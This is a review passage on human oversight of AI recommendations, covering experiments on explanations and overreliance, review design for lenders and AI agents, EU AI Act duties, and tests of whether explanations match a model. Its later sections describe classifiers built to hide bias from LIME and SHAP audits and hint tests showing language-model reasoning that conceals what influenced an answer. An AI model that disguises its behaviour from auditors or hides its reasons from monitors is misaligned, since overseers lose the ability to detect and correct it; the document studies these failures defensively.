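Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared formats of AI advice in a larger trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

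Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. But the advice they saw was also more accurate. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first diagnosis was right in 65%.

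The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, but it had no significant benefit when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They note that the second method excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference. Even so, a good part of the 12 points may reflect better diagnoses.

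The trial also shows how often radiologists followed GPT-4 in each of the four combinations of right and wrong. For the list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis.

| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
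| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. That seems right when reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with a single diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30.4%) as with hardly any explanation (25.0% and 30.6%). The 30.4% figure comes from only four cases, and the cases differ from cell to cell, so small differences in the table mean little.

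The list did surprisingly badly. In three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was listed second, yet radiologists mostly stayed with the first. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. That could explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that were not on the list, but it would not explain why they passed over a correct diagnosis in second place.

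Radiologists in the trial accepted 94% of correct diagnoses that came with wrong step-by-step explanations, so the faulty reasoning passed review along with the diagnosis. They were not asked to mark errors in the explanations, so some may have noticed errors and ignored them.

Explanations that highlight parts of an image have not done much better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The last increase was not significant. Such images may have other uses, such as helping developers look for shortcuts the model has learned.

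### Comparing the explanation with the evidence

In most of these experiments, people had to judge an explanation from what they already knew. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, also gave participants the documents the AI had used. The 208 participants each assessed eight factual claims. For each claim, they saw the AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the evidence. Half the verdicts were wrong, and participants could either use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research.

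One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage, restated in a sentence.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
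| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to make people more careful, but some participants found them confusing. One explanation listed a phrase from the evidence as a reason for less certainty only because the phrase resembled the wording of the claim.

Participants turned down about 64% of the wrong verdicts by choosing "do more research", but they also chose it for 27% of the right ones. Anyone who is unsure can easily choose that option without finding the error, which matters when comparing the 64% with the lower catch rates in other experiments.

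Some participants found errors by checking the explanation against the documents. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Others said they trusted the system less when its decision contradicted the evidence. Checking documents is a practical way to detect false content because an operator can look up a quotation without being an expert on the subject. But the operator needs the right documents, and participants complained that they couldn't tell where the documents came from. Some took statistics as a sign of a reliable source.

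People who saw an explanation opened less of the evidence, so the explanations may have saved them some reading. But they accepted wrong verdicts about as often as people who saw no explanation.

### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations rarely enable a person and an AI to do better together than either would alone, because an explanation helps only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify.

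Suppose a loan officer has twelve minutes for each application and a full check takes fifteen. An explanation that reads "monthly repayments exceed income; see page 3 of the bank statement" might reduce the check to two minutes. A chart that gives −0.15 to employment history and −0.08 to existing debt takes time to read, and the officer still has to do the full check to decide whether the applicant should get the loan. The officer is likely to approve the recommendation with or without the chart.

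Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) report a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They borrow a cost-benefit model from behavioural economics, in which a person can accept the AI's answer, do the task alone, or check the answer, perhaps with the help of the explanation. People weigh the effort of the last two options against what they stand to gain. They argue that many earlier experiments found no reduction in overreliance because the explanations did not make checking any less work. They expect people to check more and accept fewer wrong answers when an explanation does reduce that work, or when more is at stake.

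This contradicts the view that explanations never reduce overreliance, but it doesn't really contradict Fok and Weld. In both papers, the benefit depends on how much effort checking takes. They differ mainly on how often an explanation reduces that effort.

The fact-checking experiment gives this idea some support. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, which put the evidence behind links to other websites, people clicked only 10–28% of the time. In this experiment, the documents were a click away in the same window. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. Convenience probably explains much of the increase, but it may not explain all of it because the tasks were different.

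Getting people to look at the evidence was easier than getting them to catch more errors. The logic puzzle results also conflict with a simple version of the theory. Cabitza and colleagues point out that students could easily have checked the suggested answers, yet misleading explanations still lowered their accuracy. The bird experts could compare a photograph with three pictures in seconds, but they usually gave up a correct answer when all three pictures showed the wrong species. People are more likely to check when it takes little effort, but a convincing explanation can change what they believe before they check anything and make checking seem unnecessary. Some designers have therefore proposed showing evidence for and against each option instead of a single recommendation.

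Fok and Weld's test also concerns only whether the answer is correct. An operator can use page 3 of the bank statement to confirm that the decision to decline is sound, but not that the model relied on the repayments.

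## Designing the review: which cases, what operators see and what they can change

A lender that wants its loan officers to check a model has to decide which applications they review, what they see on the screen, how they can object, and how much time and authority they have. Researchers have tested some of these choices in experiments, but for others the lender has little more than argument to guide it.

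### Which cases to review

Reviewing every case is the obvious policy when each decision matters a great deal to someone, but it leaves a fixed number of officers only a few minutes for each application, and they spend as much time on a routine approval as on a doubtful decline. The problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

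A common alternative is to send operators only the cases where the model's confidence is low. Suppose a lender's model makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the officers have time to check 200. If the model is wrong on 30% of the 200 cases where it is least confident, those cases contain 60 errors. A random 200 would contain about 20. Selecting by confidence therefore shows the officers three times as many errors, but the other 40 take effect without review.

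The confidence scores can be accurate despite those 40 errors. If the model is 95% confident about each of the remaining 800 cases and right about 95% of them, it still gets 5%, or 40, wrong. Real scores may well be less accurate, because the model computes its confidence from the same inputs and learned patterns as its recommendation. A strong shortcut, such as the postcode, can make it both wrong and confident. If a data feed has turned nine years of employment into 0.9, the model's input contains no sign that the figure is wrong.

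The score also measures confidence in the recommendation, not in the explanation. An applicant with unmanageable debts is easy to decline with high confidence, so an officer who sees only low-confidence cases would rarely see that application or the false reason attached to it.

A random sample of the confident cases would include some of these and let the lender estimate how many errors it is missing. But in the example above, an officer would have to check about 20 confident cases to find one wrong recommendation. It seems sensible to spend most of the review time on low-confidence cases and the rest on a random sample of the others, with a larger sample if the errors are rare.

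Lenders can also select cases by what is at stake. Because people can't approve every action an AI agent takes, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends deciding which actions need a human decision by their risk, reversibility and sensitivity. For a lender, that is a reason to check declines more often than approvals, since a wrong decline, unlike a bad loan, doesn't eventually show up in the accounts.

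The same document suggests relaxing the approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. That is reasonable only if the evidence of reliability comes from properly checked cases. Mitchell and colleagues point out that operators may disagree with an agent less often because they have become more willing to go along with it, rather than because it has improved.

Designers of reviews for agents must also decide how much a person reviews at once. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one step. An officer might approve "send revised offers to the 40 applicants on this list" without seeing that the agent had entered an interest rate of 0.79% instead of 7.9%. Approving every step separately would bring back the fatigue.

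Mitchell and colleagues suggest a compromise called batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. Software can check anything that needs no judgement, such as whether a rate is within the permitted range, and the agent must wait for explicit approval before it does anything with serious consequences. In this example, it could prepare all 40 letters but would need approval to send them.

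### What operators see, and when

If the recommendation appears first, it can influence how the operator reads everything else. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of cognitive forcing as a remedy. Its experiment with 199 people compared ordinary AI explanations with three cognitive forcing designs, in which participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

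The doctors in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues gained nothing from answering first, so a lender can't count on its officers benefiting from it. The lender still has a reason to ask officers to answer first, because this records what they thought before they saw the recommendation. It can then see how often they abandon a correct answer, which it couldn't learn from the final decisions alone. But answering first takes extra time on every case, including the many where the model is right, and a hurried officer could enter a token answer.

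A milder approach is to leave part of the form empty. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested a system called FeedbackWriter with 11 teaching assistants and 354 students on a university economics course. For each item in the marking scheme, the AI highlighted the relevant sentences in the essay, judged whether the student had met the requirement, and drafted a comment. The system filled in the AI's judgement in advance but left the comment box empty until the teaching assistant inserted the draft or wrote a comment. In interviews, the teaching assistants said that they formed their own view before checking the AI's. The interface did not require this, so the only evidence for it is their own account.

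The highlights put evidence beside each judgement. One assistant described reading around the highlighted passage to work out why the AI's judgement differed. A lender could similarly link "short employment history" to the employer's letter. If the letter shows nine years, the officer can find the false statement in seconds. But if it shows seven months and the model relied on the postcode, the link makes an unfaithful explanation look better supported.

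Another option is to show operators arguments for and against each possible answer, without a recommendation. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* with 450 people in Germany, most of whom would have had no reason to know the law involved. Each participant reviewed 12 social media posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose which legal provision an illegal post broke.

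One group of 150 had no AI help. Another saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. For both groups with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. For the post it got wrong, the wrong provision highlighted for the second group also had the stronger supporting arguments in the third group's display.

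| | Single suggestion | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Chose a severe action after an overly broad AI suggestion | 81.5% | 91.7% |

The 28-point difference in the first row is large and statistically significant. The display helped most when the wrong provision closely resembled the right one, and less when the wrong provision was irrelevant, because people often noticed irrelevant provisions without the display.

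The results in the other rows are less certain. The difference in accuracy when the AI was right could be due to chance, and the difference in time was borderline significant. The last row covers over-removal, the risk that people will demand harsher action than a post warrants. The for-and-against display did not reduce this risk, and the apparent increase was not significant. Participants could pick the right law and still ask for too severe a penalty, and the arguments about provisions did nothing to prevent that.

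Whether the display is worth having depends on how often the AI is wrong. If *a* is the share of cases where the AI is right, and the table's figures are taken at face value, the two displays lead to equally many correct answers when

82.0*a* + 74.0(1 − *a*) = 86.7*a* + 46.0(1 − *a*)

which gives *a* ≈ 0.86. Below that, people do better with arguments for and against. Above it, they do slightly better with a single suggestion, because the small loss on the AI's correct answers applies to so many cases. If that small loss was only chance, arguments for and against would be more accurate at any error rate, though still slower. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest reserving them for uncertain or high-risk cases. Choosing the uncertain ones by the model's confidence would again leave out its confident errors.

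The second display added arguments and also removed the highlighted answer, so either change could have produced the benefit. Offering more options doesn't seem to be enough. Raters in the study by Shi and colleagues who saw several candidate answers became worse at correcting the AI's errors, and radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses mostly stayed with the first. Those lists gave reasons in favour of their entries, so the benefit may come from the arguments against an answer, but that needs a separate test.

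Participants also had to write down why they thought a post was illegal. Two trained assessors rated these reasons, and neither kind of AI help improved them, even when participants chose better answers. This is a problem for developers who hope to learn from what operators write.

### What operators can mark and change

If a review form has only "accept" and "reject" buttons, an officer who agrees with a decline but objects to the reason cannot record the objection. A more useful form would offer four separate responses.

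| The officer marks | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Record the right answer, use the case in training, and look for similar errors. The mark doesn't show why the model was wrong. |
| Right answer, wrong reason | Test whether the model relied on the stated reason. If it did, change the model. If it didn't, repair the explanation software. |
| False statement | Trace the statement to its source, correct the record or the software that wrote it, and run the case again if the model used the false figure. |
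| Cannot tell | Find out what evidence was missing and pass the case to someone who has it. The mark is neither an approval nor a correction. |

Officers should be able to mark more than one, since a wrong answer can come with a false statement.

"Right answer, wrong reason" is the hardest mark to use. One officer might choose it because the explanation names the postcode, and another because it gives employment history when the debts look far more important. In the first case, the model may have used the postcode and need retraining. In the second, the model may have relied on the debts, and only the explanation is wrong. Only testing the model can show which is the case, so the developer has to do this before using the correction.

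Without a "cannot tell" option, officers who lack the evidence have to guess, and accepting is probably the easiest guess. But the option also lets them avoid difficult cases, as "do more research" may have done in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. Asking officers to name the missing document would make the option slightly less convenient but much more useful to the developer.

Letting officers edit the explanation directly is also risky. An officer who replaces "postcode" with "existing debt" may make the letter to the applicant more sensible but misrepresent what the model did. If the officer independently decided to decline because of the debt, that is a real reason for the final decision, but it is the officer's reason and not the model's. The form needs separate fields for the system's explanation and the officer's reason, so that neither overwrites the other.

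Even a good form may collect few corrections to explanations. In the teaching trial, the assistants changed 2,747 of the AI's judgements, or 11.3%, but moved its highlights only 11 times in 703 essays. The highlights were probably less accurate than this suggests. The assistants said they used the highlights to find the relevant text and saw little point in adjusting them afterwards. They corrected the judgements because those determined the student's score.

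Loan officers are also likely to leave explanations uncorrected if correcting them has no effect on the application in front of them. The lender could require officers to respond to the explanation in a sample of cases and give them time to do so. It should not treat an unchanged explanation as approved. The assistants also did not necessarily approve the 88.7% of judgements they left unchanged, because the AI had filled those in and the assistants could keep them without doing anything.

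A correction may also reveal a fault in the instructions. On first drafts, the assistants changed an average of 4.7 judgements per essay in the first assignment and 0.7 in the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer marking criteria and recommend using disagreements to find criteria that need rewriting. The two groups of assistants swapped conditions between assignments, so a different group checked the AI's judgements each time. The drop is therefore unlikely to have come from the same people growing tired of making corrections, though the second group may have been less inclined to disagree.

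The assistants found that the AI tended to be too strict, and several said they preferred this to an AI that was too lenient. If it wrongly reports that something is missing, they can look for it in the essay, but they may never check a requirement it wrongly reports as met. The trial didn't include a lenient AI, so it doesn't show whether they would have corrected one less often. A study of Greek teachers by Goulas and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that strict errors are easier to correct. The teachers' grades stayed further from the fair grade when a harsh suggestion came from an algorithm than when it came from a colleague. However, those teachers saw only a suggested grade, whereas FeedbackWriter linked each criticism to a particular requirement and passage. A strict system may be easier to correct only when it shows the operator where to look.

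### Time, training and authority

AI assistance doesn't necessarily make a review quicker. The teaching assistants took about as long to mark an essay with FeedbackWriter as without it. They wrote more comments with it, and their students' revised drafts scored about 5 percentage points higher after statistical adjustment. However, the same kind of AI pipeline produced both the suggestions and the scores. A lender that expects AI to halve its review time should find out which checks its officers would skip to save that time.

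Mitchell and colleagues worry more about effects over months or years. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that operators lose skill as a machine takes over their work, and so are least prepared when they have to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make this worse, because the operator must follow long plans and many intermediate actions while doing little of the work.

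The paper recommends that operators regularly do the underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks, and rotate between tasks. Organisations should also remove targets that reward fast approval, and nobody should review an action they would benefit from approving. A loan officer who earns a bonus for each completed loan, for example, has a reason to approve a recommendation that is too generous. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper doesn't test them on operators of AI agents. One advantage of breaks and rotation is that they don't depend on operators noticing when they are tired.

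One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often partway through a complicated plan. That is a good answer for agents, but it is less convincing for a loan officer who reads one recommendation at a time with the file open, which is closer to judging a search result.

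Operators may also have formal authority to reject recommendations but find it hard to use. If an officer can accept a recommendation with one click but needs a manager's signature and a written justification to reject it, many will accept recommendations they doubt. Requiring a short reason for either decision would reduce that pressure.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides these responsibilities between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. For some remote biometric identification systems, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone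 acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Neither article specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch or how long a review should take. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can add an on-screen warning about overreliance, but the lender using the system decides how many applications each officer must finish in a day.

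These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. Systems in use before that date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore introduce a model in November 2027 and stay exempt as long as it doesn't change the design significantly.

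The amendment also weakened a separate staff-training duty that already applies. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, as far as they could. They now only have to support its development, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The specific training requirement in Article 26 remains.

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 86*, someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on an Annex III system's output has the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. There are exceptions, including for critical infrastructure, and the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

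Article 86 is not named in the postponement and falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed, so it is unclear how much an applicant can rely on the article before December 2027.

An older right in EU data protection law already covers fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted it in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

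Because of the words "actually applied", a letter that blames the declined loan on a short employment history would fall short if the model had relied on the postcode, as it would under the American credit rules. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. To do that accurately, the lender has to change the data and run the model again.

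## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The simplest way to test an explanation is to change the applicant's data and run the model again.

Reading an explanation can't replace testing whether it matches the model. Suppose a lender has two models, one that relies on employment history and one that relies on the postcode. Both decline the same applicant with the explanation "short employment history", so the officer sees the same thing whichever model is running. The models differ only in how they treat other applications, such as one from the same person at a different address, so a tester has to create some of those.

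### Changing one input at a time

Suppose the applicant has seven months in the job and scores 0.41, and the lender approves anyone who scores 0.60 or more. The tester replaces the seven months with the average for all applicants and rescores the application with every other field unchanged. The tester then restores the seven months and changes the postcode. Since postcodes have no average, the tester tries several others and averages the scores.

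| Application | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0.41 | |
| Average employment history | 0.42 | +0.01 |
| Other postcodes (average score) | 0.63 | +0.22 |

The model would still have recommended declining the applicant if their work record had been average, but it would have recommended approval if their postcode had been typical. If these figures are correct, the work record cited in the explanation hardly mattered, and the postcode, which the explanation omits, decided the outcome. The figures don't show that the postcode is a bad reason, or that it decides other applications.

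Changing only the cited input would have shown that the explanation was wrong, but not what the model used instead. It can also miss an error. If substituting the average employment history had raised the score by 0.12, the explanation would have looked correct even though it left out the larger influence. Changing uncited inputs also gives the tester a baseline. If replacing almost any field moves the score by about 0.01, then employment history mattered no more than most other fields.

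Changing each input once in a model with 200 inputs takes 200 runs, which is easy for a computer. Changing every pair takes 19,900. Pairs matter because one input can hide the effect of another. Suppose a different model subtracts 0.20 if the applicant has a short work history or a high-risk postcode, but never subtracts it twice. For someone with both, replacing only one leaves the score unchanged, and the tester might conclude that neither matters. SHAP averages an input's effect over combinations of the others, so it would give each −0.10. A feature attribution can therefore disagree with a single replacement without being wrong. In the lender's case, the tester should also replace both inputs together. If the score rises only to 0.64, employment history hardly matters with either postcode.

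Correlated inputs cause a similar problem. The application might also record how many months of salary payments the applicant's bank account shows. If that figure nearly always matches the time in the job, the model may get the short work history from it. Replacing only the employment field would then barely change the score, and the tester would wrongly reject a faithful explanation. Changing related fields together is safer, but the tester has to know the data well enough to recognise them.

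Replacing a field can also create an application that no real person would submit. For example, giving a 22-year-old applicant the average employment history of nine years implies that they started work at 13. Combining a new postcode with the old rent can be just as unrealistic. The model had few or no such cases to learn from, so part of the 0.22 might come from the odd combination rather than the postcode. The tester can reduce this risk by using values from similar real applicants and by checking the spread of results as well as the average. An increase of 0.18 to 0.25 across ten plausible postcodes would be convincing. A range from −0.05 to 0.45 would mean the result depends heavily on which postcode the tester picks.

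### Models built to look innocent

A dishonest developer can exploit these unrealistic cases to hide a model's bias from LIME and SHAP, which also alter inputs and observe the outputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built racist classifiers that were biased on real data but received innocuous explanations from both methods. Their datasets included COMPAS, which contains risk scores for criminal defendants.

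*SHLIME* (2025), a later paper on defending the two methods, describes the disguised model as behaving identically to the biased one on real-world data. The two models must therefore differ in how they treat artificial cases. A lender's disguised model could score real applicants by postcode and artificial-looking ones by income. A regulator who can only submit applications and see the scores would get a reassuring attribution.

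Slack and colleagues showed that someone can fake an attribution, so the regulator has good reason not to accept a supplier's attributions as proof of fairness. They didn't show that honest developers' attributions are usually wrong. The regulator could also compare the model's decisions for real applicants who are alike in most respects but live in different districts. Disguising the model can't hide bias in that comparison unless it also removes the bias from the decisions.

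### Scrambling the model

Changing inputs tests the explanation of one decision. To test the software that produces the explanations, a tester can replace the neural network's weights with random numbers. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the network has learned. Replacing them erases that learning, so an explanation that depended on it should change.

A model might compute its score as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights. The gradient method measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly, so its explanation of this model is *w*₁ and *w*₂, and changing the weights changes the explanation.

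In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight parts of an image. They scrambled networks one layer after another, starting at the output, and compared the highlighted images at each stage. The gradient method and GradCAM passed because their images changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because they produced nearly the same image no matter how much of the network was scrambled.

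The researchers also shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

A person looking at the images could easily have missed the problem. With another method, Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers scrambled several blocks of the network, even though the positive and negative scores no longer correlated with the originals. An edge detector, which finds outlines without using a trained model, produced images very similar to some of the explanations. An operator may find a highlighted bird convincing simply because the photograph contains a bird.

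Later work weakened the case against Guided Backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of one digit on a blank background has only one thing to highlight. The method might highlight the digit even for a random network, so similar images from trained and random networks don't prove that the method ignores the model. They added shapes to pictures of digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and both results looked different from the random network's. It also worked on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label.

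Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the scrambling test may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods, since both of the methods they examined could pass it. Their finding is a better defense of a method than of any particular highlighted image it produces. An image that would look the same with a scrambled network may still highlight the right object, but an operator can't use it as evidence of what the model learned. It makes sense to run the test on the kind of cases operators will review. Even then, passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way, not that it identifies the right inputs.

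### Planting a shortcut

Testers don't know the right explanation for an ordinary model's decisions. Researchers can get around this by training a model to rely on a shortcut they chose.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

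To check that the model had learned the shortcut, they took images it had put in other classes, added the tag, and counted how many moved to the class associated with the tag. This applies the input-changing test to a whole set of images. If more than 85% moved, they considered the model to be relying on the shortcut. A normal model had to stay below 10% for every shortcut and class.

The ideal explanation would highlight only the tag. The researchers compared four attribution methods with that ideal, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. On the hand X-rays, the methods averaged 0.65 to 0.81 when the model relied on the tag, so they tended to highlight it. But they averaged 0.46 to 0.61 for a normal model that saw the same tagged X-rays, so an operator may see the tag highlighted even when the model doesn't rely on it. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied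 on the blur.

These results apply when the tester already suspects the shortcut. A tester who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, where the explanation has no tag to highlight. The methods could not conclusively reveal the problem in that case.

In a study from the same paper, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a model that relied on one was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations seem to have made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been told about possible shortcuts, only one method, TCAV, brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a concept the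 user supplies, so someone has to think of the hospital tag before TCAV can test for it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even when people can't see it. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using only their explanations, and tested it on networks it had not seen. When the explanations were highlighted images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square shortcut, 83% for a stripe and 72% for random noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on images without the shortcut, as long as they came from the class the researchers had linked to the shortcut.

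That counts against the idea that the explanations contain no information, but it doesn't give a lender a usable test. The classifier learned from 140 networks with known answers, all trained for the same shortcut experiment. A lender usually has one model and doesn't know what to look for.

More recent methods for models that combine images and text have similar trouble. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two models with the same architecture to answer questions about coloured shapes on a grid, such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. One model's training images included red squares in the wrong places, so it had to learn to use position. In the other model's training images, every red square was in the right place, so counting all of them always gave the correct answer.

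The shortcut model scored 100% on its own kind of data but only 49% when red squares could also appear in the wrong places. On one set of counting questions with two reference objects, it scored 8%. It still correctly answered every simple question that didn't involve position, which is strong evidence that it had learned the intended shortcut.

A good explanation method should clearly distinguish the model that used position from the shortcut model. The test measured what share of the highlighting fell on the objects needed for the correct answer. With MULTIVIZ, the share was about 0.44 for both models. With MULTISHAP, it was 0.616 for the model that used position and 0.689 for the shortcut model, so anyone who took a higher share to mean better reasoning would choose the wrong model. A third method, DIME, spread its highlighting so widely that some of it landed on the right objects by accident.

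Two sets of images can differ and still have the same average, so the MULTIVIZ result doesn't prove that its explanations were identical. The grids are also far simpler than a medical scan or a loan file. But relying on a method in a hospital would be rash if it can't distinguish two models this different in such a simple setting.

Developers can also look for unsuspected shortcuts by comparing explanations across many cases. A tool called SpRAy groups similar attribution images. A cluster that highlights the corner of an X-ray might lead someone to a hospital marker there. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia model that relied on such a marker. They found that SpRAy works poorly when features are complex or when very few images lack the shortcut. Those few images are the most likely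 to expose the shortcut.

Operators can help with this testing even though they can't see what the model relied on. An officer who reports that good applicants from one district keep getting declined gives the tester a specific input to change. Such a report is much easier to investigate than a vague worry that the model has learned something wrong.

### Adding a hint to a language model's question

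A written rationale often comes without scores for each input, so researchers add something to the question and see whether the model's reasoning admits its influence. *CRoS* (2026) takes this approach from earlier studies, including work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025). The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and keep the ones it answers correctly.
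2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model changes to that wrong answer.
4. Count how many of those explanations acknowledge the hint's influence.

For example, if 200 of 1,000 answers change to the suggested one and 60 of those explanations cite the hint as an influence, the score is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. The score excludes the other 800 answers. If a model rarely follows hints, there are few cases to score, so the number of changed answers matters as well as the percentage.

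Starting with correct answers makes it easier to attribute a later mistake to the hint. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, because a model could pick the suggested answer to a multiple-choice question by chance. A language model's answers to the same question can still vary between runs, so it is worth repeating the questions without the hint to see how often the answers change anyway.

A lender could run the same test on a language model that recommends decisions and writes the reasons. The tester takes a file the model approves and adds a note that the branch manager expects a decline. If the recommendation changes to "decline" and the rationale mentions only the applicant's debts, the rationale has left out the note that changed the result. The debts were in the file both times, so they can't explain the change by themselves.

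The test has to check whether the reasoning uses the hint, not just whether it mentions it. The judging instructions in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separate reasoning that never refers to the hint, reasoning that mentions it without depending on it, and reasoning that uses it as a reason. If the rationale notes the manager's view but bases the decline entirely on the debts, it mentions the hint without disclosing its influence. A search for the word "manager" would wrongly count that as an honest account. *CRoS* uses another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to make the judgement, which is quick but adds a possible source of error.

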